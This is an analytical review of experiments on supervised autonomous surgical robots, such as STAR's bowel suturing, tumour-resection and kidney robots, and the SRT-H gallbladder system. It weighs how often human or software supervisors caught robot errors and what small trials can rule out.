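When a surgeon sews a long wound with one continuous thread, an assistant usually grips the loose thread after each stitch and pulls it out of the way. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 160 demonstrations to teach a cheap open-source robot arm to do this job alongside a surgeon. They compared four learned programs on a silicone skin pad. In the first test, a person held the thread still and the robot had to grip it without help. The best program succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts (75%), and most of its failures came from misjudging depth.

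That program then worked with a surgeon who sewed a skin pad in five rounds of five stitches. The surgeon could nudge the thread by a few millimetres, as with a human assistant, as long as this did not slow the work. Wang and colleagues counted a workflow-breaking failure when the robot missed so badly that the surgeon had to let go of the needle holder or forceps and correct it by hand. By this standard, the robot followed the thread correctly in 23 of 25 stitches (92%). Both failures came on the fifth stitch of a round, so three of the five rounds had no interruptions.

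The rise from 75% to 92% may not be due to the surgeon, because the second test was also more lenient. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five even if the true success rates were equal. Wang and colleagues note the difference in conditions and do not present the two figures as a measure of the surgeon's contribution.

Their definition of failure is still useful because it separates help that takes the surgeon almost no time or effort from help that interrupts the operation. But it counts a stitch that needed a nudge the same as one the robot got right by itself, and Wang and colleagues don't report the number of nudges, so the robot's first-attempt success rate can't be worked out. The errors were also errors of execution, since the robot always had the same job and the surgeon decided where every stitch went.

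### Help when the robot is stuck

In two other experiments from 2026, the person supplied a decision that the robot could not make. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System* (Kume, Taira and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pushes a colonoscope, a flexible camera for examining the large bowel, through a plastic model of the colon. Its software learned from insertions by an expert who had done more than 10,000 colonoscopies. Every 0.05 seconds, the software uses the camera image to choose whether to advance, retreat or bend the tip.

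The robot completed 62 of 72 insertions by itself. In each of the other ten, the software failed to determine the next action at some point, and an operator took over to get past that point. All ten were then completed. If those runs would otherwise have stalled, human help raised the completion rate from 86% to 100%. The assisted runs took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 2.9 for the unassisted runs and 1.4 for the expert.

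This result is the closest to a measured benefit for decisions, but it covers only the kind of failure that is easiest to notice. The robot had visibly run out of choices, so the operator did not have to detect a wrong one. Kume and colleagues also excluded 15 runs in which lubricant on the lens made the image unreadable. If those count as failures, the robot alone completed 62 of 87 insertions, or 71%. The model colon was also in its simplest configuration, without the loops that make real insertions difficult.

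In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on live rabbits. They recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, and trained the robot on 849 of these recordings. The robot then operated on four other rabbits under the surgeon's supervision and completed three of the operations.

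Yee and colleagues intended the robot to recognise from the video which phase it was in (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting). That part of the software failed with the endoscope they used in the live operations, so the surgeon selected each phase with a key press and the robot carried it out. Five checks also had to pass before the cutting current could flow, including a safety lock that the operator controlled.

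In this experiment, the surgeon decided when to move on to the cut, a decision that a robot could get badly wrong. But Yee and colleagues did not run the operation with the robot choosing its own phases, so nobody knows how many wrong choices the surgeon prevented. The success rate is also very uncertain because the experiment used only four animals. It shows that a surgeon can choose what to do next while the robot controls the movements, which is a different job from watching a robot that makes that choice itself.

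### A wrong turn that most supervisors missed

The experiment with the best design for this question did not involve surgery. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* had 27 people supervise a robot exploring tunnels in a simulator. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced, with their most relevant experience being with the simulator itself. Everyone watched the same four recordings of the robot and could intervene once in each by giving it a new destination. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that point and compared the area the robot covered with what it covered when left alone.

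On average, the robot covered more ground with help from experienced and intermediate supervisors than alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, and some of their interventions made its performance worse. In one tunnel, novice and intermediate supervisors sent the robot into a narrow passage where it was likely to struggle.

In three of the four tunnels the robot got physically stuck, which is easy to see. In the other tunnel it made what amounts to a decision error when it reached a junction and chose a longer branch it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this error, and the robot did better alone in that tunnel than with human help. This may be partly because the wrong turn came near the end of the mission, and participants who had already intervened could not do so again.

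Even so, this result counts against the claim that supervisors reduce decision errors. People could help a robot that had stopped moving, but they mostly failed to correct one that was moving without hesitation in the wrong direction. A surgical robot clipping the wrong duct would be more like the robot moving in the wrong direction than the one that had stopped.

The supervisors' confidence was a poor guide to their usefulness. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices gave it 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group (6.8), while intermediates gave it only 4.2. The novices also intervened earliest. The experienced supervisors waited longer to see whether the robot would recover on its own, which seems to have helped in a tunnel, where waiting only loses time, but could be dangerous when the robot is holding scissors.

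The results suggest that experience matters, although only five people were in the experienced group and the overall difference between the groups was modest (*p* = 0.036). But those five differed from the others largely in their familiarity with the robot's software and how it tends to fail. A surgeon who has removed thousands of gallbladders may still be a novice at judging when a particular robot is about to go wrong.

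## Supervised suturing in artificial tissue and live pigs

The developers of STAR, the bowel-sewing robot, have counted how often a person had to correct it. Most surgical robots have no published count of this kind, so STAR offers a rare chance to estimate how a robot would perform without its supervisor. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of supervised autonomy.

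Surgeons call the task an anastomosis, which means joining two open ends of a tube. US surgeons do it more than a million times a year. Stitches that are too shallow or too far apart can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen.

### The open operations of 2016

For the first version, a team at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, brought the bowel outside the pig's body, held it still, and put fluorescent tags on it. A near-infrared camera followed the tags, while a second camera recorded the tissue's shape in three dimensions. The robot then planned a line of stitches and sewed them while a person monitored every sub-step. *A Biocompatible Near-Infrared 3D Tracking System* (Decker, Shademan and colleagues, 2017) reports a tracking accuracy of 1.61 mm for slow movements, and 1.71 mm when blood and tissue covered the tags.

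STAR operated on four live pigs, and according to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, all four survived without complications. Its fastest sewn join in these pigs took 35 minutes, compared with eight minutes for an experienced surgeon sewing by hand. Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* reports that STAR's joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as hand-sewn ones before leaking, which the researchers attributed to better spacing of the stitches. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) quotes the researchers as finding no significant difference between STAR and the surgeons in how often they misplaced the needle.

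Accounts of how much help the robot had differ slightly. Strickland, in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, writes that researchers intervened in about 40% of trials and that STAR did the other 60% on its own. Scientific American says the robot worked autonomously for 60% of "the experiment". The most precise figure is in the group's later paper, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), which reports that 57.8% of stitches needed no adjustment. The two news reports are probably rounding this number, because a robot that needs adjusting in four stitches out of ten would almost never complete a whole join unaided.

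Peter Kim, a paediatric surgeon on the team, insisted that STAR could have managed without the help. He told reporters, "we were like parents with a young child that was about to walk". If he was right, some of the adjustments were unnecessary and 57.8% is an underestimate of what the robot could do. The team could have tested this only by letting the robot work without intervening.

Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, told Strickland that staplers can do much of this work in seconds, so the task did not justify such elaborate equipment. He also pointed out that humans had placed the tags. This second objection is the important one for decision errors, because the tags marked where to sew and the robot never had to work out which tissue to join.

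### Sewing through keyholes

The 2022 version operated through small openings in the abdomen, with the bowel hanging from temporary stitches inside. The tissue now moved with every breath, and the openings restricted the instruments. One robot arm held a motorised suturing tool and another held the cameras. The operator no longer had to monitor each sub-step. In a preprint, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), the group rated this system at level 3 of autonomy, but replaced that label with "enhanced autonomy" in the published paper.

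A join went like this:

1. The operator started the planning. A neural network followed the fluorescent markers to find the pause between breaths, and the camera then measured the shape of the tissue.
2. The software generated two plans. Both spaced the stitches evenly, about 3 mm apart, and one added extra stitches at the corners, where it is hard to prevent leaks. The software also predicted whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and replaced plans it judged unusable.
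3. The operator chose one of the two plans.
4. The robot put in a stitch, waited for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
5. The camera took another image. If a marker had moved more than 3 mm, the software alerted the operator to start a new plan, because the tissue had then shifted by more than half the size of the tool's jaw. Otherwise it suggested keeping the old plan.
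6. If the stitch had missed, or had caught only one of the two layers of bowel, the operator adjusted the tool's position slightly on the screen and repeated it.

Choosing a plan was not very demanding, because the same software generated both options and they differed only at the corners. The software also prompted the operator when the tissue moved. Missed stitches were harder to catch, because the operator had to notice them without a prompt while watching a two-dimensional image. The robot had no sensor to detect whether both tissue layers were inside the jaw. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add one, so that the operator would no longer have to check this.

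The operator also had almost no chance of stopping a bad stitch once it had begun. The needle passed through the tissue in half a second, not much longer than Pfister and colleagues' participants needed to release a switch. The operator could do little more than approve the position beforehand or repair the stitch afterwards.

Some of the robot's decisions were even harder to supervise. The network that detected pauses in breathing was right in 91.5% of tests on artificial tissue and 90% of samples from live pigs.

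### Twenty corrections in 118 stitches

Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on five samples of artificial bowel. Four surgeons did the same task both with handheld keyhole instruments and by teleoperating a da Vinci robot. A motor moved the samples to imitate breathing, and the researchers pulled each one out of shape three times during the suturing.

A correction was counted for STAR each time the operator had to fix the needle's placement, and for the surgeons each time one of them inserted the needle and immediately pulled it out. The table also includes the later trial in pigs.

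| | Joins | Stitches | Corrections per stitch | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, artificial bowel | 5 | 118 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Surgeons by hand, artificial bowel | 4 | 111 | 1.03 | 51 |
| Surgeons with da Vinci, artificial bowel | 4 | 139 | 0.44 | 32 |
| STAR, live pigs | 4 | 86 | 0.34 | 62 |
| Surgeon by hand, live pig | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 26 |

On artificial bowel, STAR needed significantly fewer corrections per stitch than the surgeons did with either technique. It also spaced its stitches more evenly. It was slower than the da Vinci, largely because replanning and supervision added about 20 minutes per sample.

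Surgeons corrected the mistakes they noticed in their own work, while someone else had to notice STAR's, which complicates the comparison of corrections. Neither count includes mistakes that nobody noticed, so an inattentive operator would have made fewer corrections and made the robot look better.

For the same reason, the count does not give the robot's error rate. In the model, the operator's corrections equal the detected errors plus any unneeded interventions. To find the detection rate, the researchers would have needed an independent check of every stitch, including those the operator let pass.

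Twelve of the 20 corrections were at the corners of the bowel. The operator moved the tool by an average of 3.1 mm, about the planned gap between two stitches, and by 6 mm at most.

STAR appears to have placed about 85% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, slightly more than the 83% Saeidi and colleagues calculate. Their calculation assumes that the 20 corrections were made on 20 different stitches. In that case, the standard deviation would have been about 0.38 corrections per stitch, but they report 0.44. That fits only if three stitches needed two corrections each, or one stitch needed three.

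This small discrepancy also gives a rough estimate of how often a correction works, which is otherwise hard to find. If each stitch was good after its last correction, 17 or 18 of the 20 corrections succeeded, or 85 to 90%. The worked example in the error model used 90%, though corrections to cuts would probably succeed far less often.

### Four pigs and one control

For the live operations, Saeidi and colleagues gave the operator the added tasks of fine-tuning the robot's position before the first stitch and approving each firing of the needle. They also lowered the speed limits and reduced the number of plan options and replanning steps. A surgeon sewed a fifth pig's bowel by hand as a control.

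In live pigs, the operator made 29 corrections in 86 stitches, twice the rate in artificial tissue. The average shift was 3.9 mm and the largest just over 8 mm. The pigs varied in size, so the ports were not always in the best place for the robot to reach the tissue. Gas leaked from the abdomen, swollen bowel did not always fit into the jaw, and the tool bent where it passed through the port.

The robot needed more corrections even though the operator had more chances to prevent a bad stitch. The difficult conditions probably explain most of this, but an operator who has to approve every needle also has more chances to object, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

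STAR got 66% of stitches right on the first try in pigs, by the paper's count, compared with 57.8% in 2016. With only 86 stitches, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so the figures alone don't establish an improvement. However, STAR's task was harder than in 2016, and the operator no longer monitored every sub-step. The surgeon who operated on the control pig repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches, but that is too small a sample to show whether the robot was better or worse.

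STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 25.6. Supervision accounted for about 10 minutes of STAR's time and planning for another 8.5. Without either, STAR would still have taken about 43 minutes.

After a week, the researchers removed the joins and raised the pressure inside them, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi) to preserve the tissue. The surgeon's only join and two of STAR's four held to that limit. STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12 psi, about a fifth and a tenth of the limit. Saeidi and colleagues found no visible difference in healing, and they conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on measures that include leak-free joins. The claim about leaks seems generous given STAR's two failures. The surgeon's single join is also little evidence of how often surgeons' joins would fail the same test.

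The number of corrections did not correspond to the strength of the join. The pig with the most corrections, 11, had a join that held to the limit, while the one with the fewest, four, had a join that failed at 0.23 psi. The operator may have overlooked some bad stitches in the weaker joins, but four animals are far too few to tell, and the weakest join also had the fewest stitches (17). A low number of corrections can mean either that the robot sewed well or that the operator missed bad stitches.

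### If nobody had corrected the robot

Even with a first-attempt success rate of 83% per stitch, the robot would probably get at least one stitch in a join wrong on the first attempt. An average join in artificial bowel took 23.6 stitches. If each had an 83% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be 0.83 to the power of 23.6, or about 1.2%. In pigs, with a rate of 66% and 21.5 stitches per join, it would be about one in 7,000.

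A robot would need to place about 97% of stitches correctly on the first attempt to complete half of its 24-stitch joins without a correction, and 99.8% to complete 95% of them.

The figure of one in 7,000 depends heavily on its assumptions. STAR's rate ranged from 54% to 83% in the four pigs. If those differences were real rather than due to chance, the average over the four animals would be about one in 300. Allowing for repeated corrections to the same stitch would raise the figure for artificial bowel to between 2 and 2.5%. Problems concentrated at the corners would instead lower the chance of finishing without a correction, because every join includes corners. Under any of these assumptions, STAR would rarely have finished a join without a correction, and every join in the pigs needed at least four.

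Unsupervised operations might have succeeded more often than this suggests, because a correction shows only that the operator was not satisfied with a stitch. A shallow stitch might have held anyway, or the neighbouring stitches might have kept the bowel closed. By the same arithmetic, the surgeon in the control operation had about one chance in 130,000 of sewing a whole join without repositioning the needle, yet that surgeon's join was sound.

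Surgeons fix their own stitches as they go, but without an operator, STAR would have moved on after a missed stitch and left a gap of about 6 mm instead of the planned two gaps of 3 mm. The bowel might tolerate one such gap but not several. Saeidi and colleagues could have tested this by letting the robot finish some artificial bowel samples uncorrected and then checking them for leaks, but they did not.

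### Was the operator a surgeon?

Even without that group, it is very likely that supervision reduced the number of badly placed stitches. STAR's operator saw a reason to correct about 15% of stitches on artificial bowel and perhaps a third in pigs. Unless most of those corrections were unneeded, the robot's error rate was far above the 0.7% break-even point in the worked example.

Most of the errors the operator prevented, though, were errors of execution. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the corrections on artificial bowel to small planning errors, errors in positioning the tool, corners that were hard to reach, and shallow stitches. Only the planning errors resemble decision errors, because the software had chosen a poor place for the stitch, and they do not report how many of the 20 corrections these caused. In the pigs, a surgeon found the loop of bowel, cut it and hung up the two ends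 before the robot started, so STAR had no opportunity to sew the wrong structure and the operator had no such error to prevent.

The claim is also about experienced surgeons, and it isn't clear that one supervised the robot. In describing the experiments, the main text of the 2022 paper always calls the supervisor "the operator". It uses "surgeon" for the people who prepared the animals and those whose suturing was compared with the robot's. For the 2016 study, Children's National describes the surgeon as the supervisor, but Strickland and Scientific American write that researchers made the adjustments. These could be the same people, since the team included surgeons.

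STAR's results show that a person can usefully correct a suturing robot, but not that the person needs surgical experience. An engineer might have done just as well, because noticing that a jaw is 3 mm out of place takes familiarity with the tool more than knowledge of anatomy. In the tunnel experiment, the most useful supervisors were those who knew the simulator.

### Cutting out tumours

The STAR researchers have also built a robot that sews blood vessels, described in *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (2024), and several that cut out tumours. Cutting is harder to supervise than sewing. A surgeon removes a tumour with a margin of healthy tissue around it, and if the robot cuts into the tumour instead, cancer cells may stay behind. An operator can see a missed stitch and repeat it, but a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed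 until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. The supervisor therefore has to catch the mistake before the robot makes the cut.

The early experiments offered little opportunity for such mistakes. In *Semi-autonomous electrosurgery for tumor resection* (Opfermann, Leonard and colleagues, 2017), STAR cut mock tumours out of pig tissue with an electrically heated tool. The target margin was 4 mm, and the average margin achieved was 3.67 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.89 mm.

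In *Autonomous System for Tumor Resection (ASTR)* (Ge, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a new two-armed robot removed six mock tumours from pig tongues, and an experienced ear, nose and throat surgeon removed three. The robot's supervisor checked the live images before each stage, approved the plan or asked for changes, and could stop the robot at any moment.

All nine mock tumours came out with clear margins. The robot's average depth error was 1.89 mm and the surgeon's was 3.02 mm, but with so few samples the difference was not significant. The robot took about nine and a half minutes per tumour and the surgeon about four. The supervisor never had to make an emergency stop. However, Ge and colleagues had drawn the outline of each tumour on the tongue in ink and marked it with fluorescent dots, so neither the robot nor the supervisor had to judge where the tumour ended.

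A supervisor watching the robot also cannot see some errors. The heated tool can injure the tissue beside the cut, and the damage is largely invisible to the naked eye until it is permanent. In *Velocity Optimization via Thermal Imaging Enhances Autonomous Tumor Resection* (Riaziat, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the robot used a heat-sensing camera to adjust its cutting speed on pig tongues. Compared with fixed speeds, this reduced heat injury by up to 52% and improved the accuracy of the cut by up to 59%. An extra sensor is likely to help more than a supervisor with this kind of error.

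### Rejecting a plan before the cut

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the group's papers to testing decision errors. In it, a robot removed tumours from artificial kidneys, which the researchers moulded from hydrogel using scans of four patients. As the robot cuts deeper, the surrounding tissue hides the tumour, so the robot has to infer where it is. A depth camera captures the visible surface, and a neural network trained on simulations of that patient's kidney estimates the rest.

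The robot then proposes its next cut. The cutting arm doesn't move until the supervisor approves the plan on a screen. If the supervisor rejects it, the robot takes a new image and starts again. Kilmer and colleagues estimate that once a cut is under way, the supervisor has only about three seconds to react, because the tool moves at 2 mm a second and the planned margin is 6 mm wide.

The robot removed eight tumours with 77 cuts, and all eight had clear margins. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times. If each request meant rejecting one plan, the supervisor rejected about one plan in five. Eight of the requests came in one operation, and two operations had none.

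Kilmer and colleagues report that the supervisor asked for a new plan when the network's picture of the anatomy differed substantially from what the supervisor saw. These mismatches occurred because the software had failed to separate the kidney cleanly from the background. The supervisor caught potential decision errors before the robot could act on them, whereas STAR's operator mostly repaired stitches that were a few millimetres off. This result is therefore better evidence for the claim than anything in the suturing trials.

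It still doesn't show how much harm the supervisor prevented, because nobody carried out the rejected plans and some of them might have been safe. Kilmer and colleagues also don't describe the supervisor as a surgeon. They invited a urological surgeon only for comparison. The surgeon removed four tumours with clear margins in just under four minutes each, while the robot took 12. At the nearest point, the surgeon's cuts were about 0.6 mm from the tumour on average, compared with 2.2 mm for the robot's.

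Tests of a second version of the robot show that a supervisor who lacks information can fail to prevent errors. This version took one image at the start and then assumed that the tumour and its margin would keep their shape. It also had a human supervisor, but it failed in all four attempts. In three, it cut into the tumour. The supervisor stopped the fourth because the cutting tool had come too close to the suction gripper. With no new images during the operation, the supervisor did not request a new plan or prevent the three bad cuts, presumably because the tissue hid the tumour from them too.

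The version that succeeded eight times out of eight had both fresh images and a supervisor who could reject plans based on them, so we can't tell how much of its advantage over the version that succeeded in none of four came from the supervisor. Separating the two effects would require testing a robot with fresh images and nobody to reject its plans. Hydrogel kidneys would suit that experiment well, because the researchers can make several copies of the same patient's kidney. They could let the robot carry out its rejected plans on a spare copy, scan the result, and count the cuts that went into the tumour.

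## A gallbladder robot that corrects its own mistakes

The kidney robot relied on a person to reject its bad plans. In SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot, software does a similar job. One program monitors the operation and sends another program instructions for recovering when something goes wrong. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that the robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human intervention. It had not been trained on any of these gallbladders.

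### Two programs and a flag

SRT-H runs on a research version of the da Vinci. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SRT-H's training data and divides this part of the operation into 17 tasks in a fixed order. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same to the right tube. The left tube is usually the cystic duct and the right one the artery to the gallbladder. After each clip or cut, the instrument returns to its starting position, where a person loads the next clip or swaps the clip applier for scissors.

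The *SRT-H* project page and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, describe how the software controls the robot:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level policy processes the five most recent images from the endoscope.
2. It produces a task instruction (such as to place the second clip on the left tube), a corrective instruction (such as to move the right gripper away from the camera), and a flag.
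3. If the flag is false, a low-level policy follows the task instruction. If the flag is true, it follows the corrective instruction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's two wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

The software's flag corresponds to a supervisor noticing a problem, and its corrective instruction to the supervisor intervening. The quantities in the error model therefore apply to the software as well as to a surgeon. The software can miss errors, interrupt a step that was going well, or respond to a real problem with the wrong correction.

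### Learning from staged mistakes

A robot trained only to copy good demonstrations has no example to follow after it makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore also recorded demonstrations in which the person at the console deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then recovered and finished the task. The data set that Hansen and colleagues describe contains about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, recorded on 34 organs.

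Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer whose group built SRT-H and who also worked on STAR, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to predict how the robot might fail and add those mistakes to the training data by hand. This limits self-correction, because the software has learned to recover from the kinds of mistakes the team predicted. A surgeon might also recognise a mistake that nobody had predicted.

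Krieger also said the robot learned from expert surgeons, but Hansen and colleagues write that two non-clinical research assistants recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. If so, people who were not surgeons taught the software to spot a badly placed clip. As with STAR's stitches, this kind of supervision seems to require practice with the robot more than years of surgical experience.

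People also taught the robot with verbal corrections. The method comes from *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), a study of robots doing tasks such as cleaning. When a robot did something badly, a person told it what to do instead, and the researchers later retrained the high-level policy on these saved corrections. The policy had rarely issued corrections before this retraining, even though its training data contained examples, but afterwards it began to issue them by itself. SRT-H's training included a similar stage, so its success without intervention depended partly on corrections people had given it during training.

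### Six corrections per operation

SRT-H corrected itself an average of six times per operation, according to ZME Science. That is 0.35 corrections for each of the 17 tasks, close to the 0.34 per stitch that STAR's operator made in live pigs. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but SRT-H clearly made mistakes regularly and still succeeded, with its software correcting them.

The project page shows three examples. In one, the grasping tool misses the gallbladder, and in another, the clip applier overshoots its target. Both are execution errors, because the intended action was correct. In the third, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and the high-level policy directs it to clip only one. This is closer to a decision error, because the clip was about to go in the wrong place.

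It is still a mild one, because the robot was going to clip and cut both tubes anyway, in an order that its training had fixed. It did not have to work out whether the tube on the left was the cystic duct or the common duct, the judgement surgeons got wrong in most of the injuries Way and colleagues studied.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports that the high-level policy predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time, and chose the right correction out of 18 possibilities 70% of the time.

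If every wrong prediction ruined the operation, 97% accuracy with one prediction for each of 17 tasks would make only about 60% of operations succeed, and the chance of eight successes in a row would be under 2%. Most wrong predictions must therefore have been harmless, or the software replaced them a few seconds later. A later attempt can also replace a wrong correction. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of being right, three attempts would produce at least one right correction 97% of the time. A third attempt can still help if the clip applier has not yet closed, but not if the scissors have already cut the wrong tube.

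The flag's 95% accuracy is harder to interpret. About 32% of the training images come from recoveries, so a flag that never signaled a problem would be right about 68% of the time. If the test images had the same mix and all of the flag's errors were missed problems, it would have detected about 84% of the problems. If all of its errors were false alarms, it would have detected every problem but interrupted about 7% of the problem-free images. Either way, it compares well with the surgeon in the worked example, who was assumed to detect 80% of problems and intervene unnecessarily 5% of the time. But the surgeon's rates were only assumptions, and the flag was tested on kinds of errors that were in its training data.

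### Taking parts of the system away

Kim and colleagues tested four reduced versions of SRT-H: one without corrective instructions, one without wrist cameras, one without the retraining on verbal corrections, and one with a single policy instead of the two-level design. The version without corrective instructions is especially relevant because it is the same kind of robot without its built-in supervisor. They conclude that the hierarchical design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions.

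In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), the version without wrist cameras succeeded in seven of nine trials, failing once at placing the third clip and once at cutting the duct. The full system did these tasks without a final failure in all eight operations. If the wrist cameras made no difference, both failures would fall among the nine trials without them about 7% of the time, so the comparison suggests that the cameras help but doesn't prove it. The result fits the kidney experiments, in which the robot without fresh images failed even with a person watching.

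Zbinden and colleagues also ran the camera-free version in a simulator that generates video of what the robot's movements would do. The failures included the scissors grabbing and cutting the wrong tube. The simulator sometimes shows physically impossible events, so this error may never happen on a real organ, but it is the kind that a supervising surgeon is supposed to prevent.

*SutureBot* (2025) used a suturing robot with the same two-level design and replaced the high-level policy with a human operator, who gave the low-level policy its instructions. The results closely matched those of the software, which suggests that having a person choose the instructions added little.

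This may only mean that choosing instructions wasn't the difficult part. In the suturing tests in *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best program completed the whole task in 25% of trials, and the others never did. If a robot cannot pass a needle reliably, a supervisor who can only tell it to pass the needle will not help much. A surgeon who can take over the instruments could still rescue the operation.

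### What eight successes can rule out

SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts, but its true failure rate could still be high. If a robot fails with probability *p*, its chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 31%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on SRT-H's failure rate. A robot that failed in one operation out of four would still succeed in all eight about 10% of the time.

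Counting tasks instead of operations gives a tighter bound. The eight operations had 17 tasks each, making 136 tasks with no final failure. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.2% per task. They probably aren't, because one organ with confusing anatomy could cause several failures. Even 2.2% is three times the 0.7% break-even point in the worked example, so SRT-H could be on either side of it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a surgeon like the one in that example would remove more errors than they added.

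Studying the rare errors that matter most would require much larger trials. Researchers would need about 830 operations in a row without a major bile duct injury to show, with the same confidence, that a robot causes such injuries in fewer than 0.36% of operations, the upper end of the range for surgeons. To show that the rate is below 0.15%, the lower end, they would need about 2,000.

### What people decided before the robot started

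These bounds apply only to organs like the eight in the test, and people had made those easier to operate on. Hansen and colleagues describe preparing the training organs, and the test organs presumably got similar treatment. Someone first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. One robot arm then held the organ still and nearly vertical, and a clamp on the duct stopped bile from leaking.

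The researchers also excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. If SRT-H would have failed on all of these, its failure rate on unselected organs would be at least 10%. Deciding that a patient's anatomy is unsuitable for the robot is an important part of a supervisor's job. Here people did it before the operation, so an operation "without human intervention" still relied on human judgement about which organs the robot should operate on.

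A later study from the same laboratory shows that unusual anatomy is a difficulty. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several programs to cut a tube that already had clips on it. Some programs learned only from a plastic model, while others also learned from surgical videos. All were tested on normal pig gallbladders and on abnormal ones, in which the duct and artery had swapped places or the dissection was incomplete. Adding the videos raised the average success rate by about 42 percentage points on normal organs and 23 points on abnormal ones.

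The programs that had learned only from the model sometimes approached the wrong tube. The videos made this less frequent, but Chen and colleagues say that success rates on real tissue could still improve considerably. These programs had no high-level policy to correct them. A person stopped any trial in which the robot seemed likely to damage the tissue, and counted it as a failure. The team did not report those stops separately from the trials that ran out of time. Separate figures would have given a rough count of how often a robot on abnormal anatomy needs a supervisor.

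The SRT-H organs also had no blood flow and did not move with breathing. The project page shows the robot working well after the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, a condition absent from its training data. This tests whether the software still works when colours change, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut vessel and hiding the duct as blood can. The pigs were healthy, whereas surgeons usually remove a human gallbladder because of disease, and inflammation can make the duct and artery hard to tell apart.

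### Adding a surgeon to the software

Although SRT-H can correct its own mistakes, its developers write on the project page that no robot learning system is perfect, and that people should be able to step in and guide one easily, especially when something unexpected happens. They favour simple methods such as spoken corrections, and they want the robot to learn from each intervention. The Robot Report gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a correction SRT-H can follow.

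When Science Friday's host asked whether such robots would work independently, Krieger answered, "Always surgeon supervision." In the eight operations, supervision prevented no errors, because nobody intervened. Supervision did slow the robot. Krieger said the team ran SRT-H slowly so that they could intervene if necessary, and in a small comparison it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It moved more smoothly than the surgeon, but neither clipped or cut anything in that comparison, because Kim and colleagues had modified the instruments so that both could work on the same organs.

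If the software corrects most missed grasps and crooked clips, the surgeon is left to catch the errors it didn't detect, which may well be harder for a person to see too. In that case, a surgeon's detection rate measured on all of the robot's mistakes would overstate how many of the remaining errors the surgeon would catch.

The surgeon also has to decide when to leave the robot alone. A surgeon who sees the clip applier heading for both tubes can't be sure the software will correct it within the next few seconds. Waiting is risky, but taking over may interrupt a correction that would have worked. With six self-corrections in an average operation, the surgeon could face this choice often.

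### From dead organs to living animals

In July 2025, Krieger said the next step for SRT-H was testing on live pigs. No such trial appears to have been published by early December 2026. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled the humanoid robot from a console, so the robot did not make the decisions. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which a robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. The robot did these assisting tasks separately and did not have to choose the next step of an operation.

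The rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues are therefore the best available indication of what happens to a robot's decisions in a living body. The phase-recognition software that failed there had much the same job as SRT-H's high-level policy. Yee and colleagues first tried it on a dead rabbit. In a typical session, it labeled the operation as being in the final phase, cutting, within about ten seconds. In the live rabbits, its labels matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among four phases.

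In the one operation that the robot did not complete, a safety limit on the arm's joints, not a wrong choice of phase, stopped the robot before it could begin, and the surgeon finished by hand.

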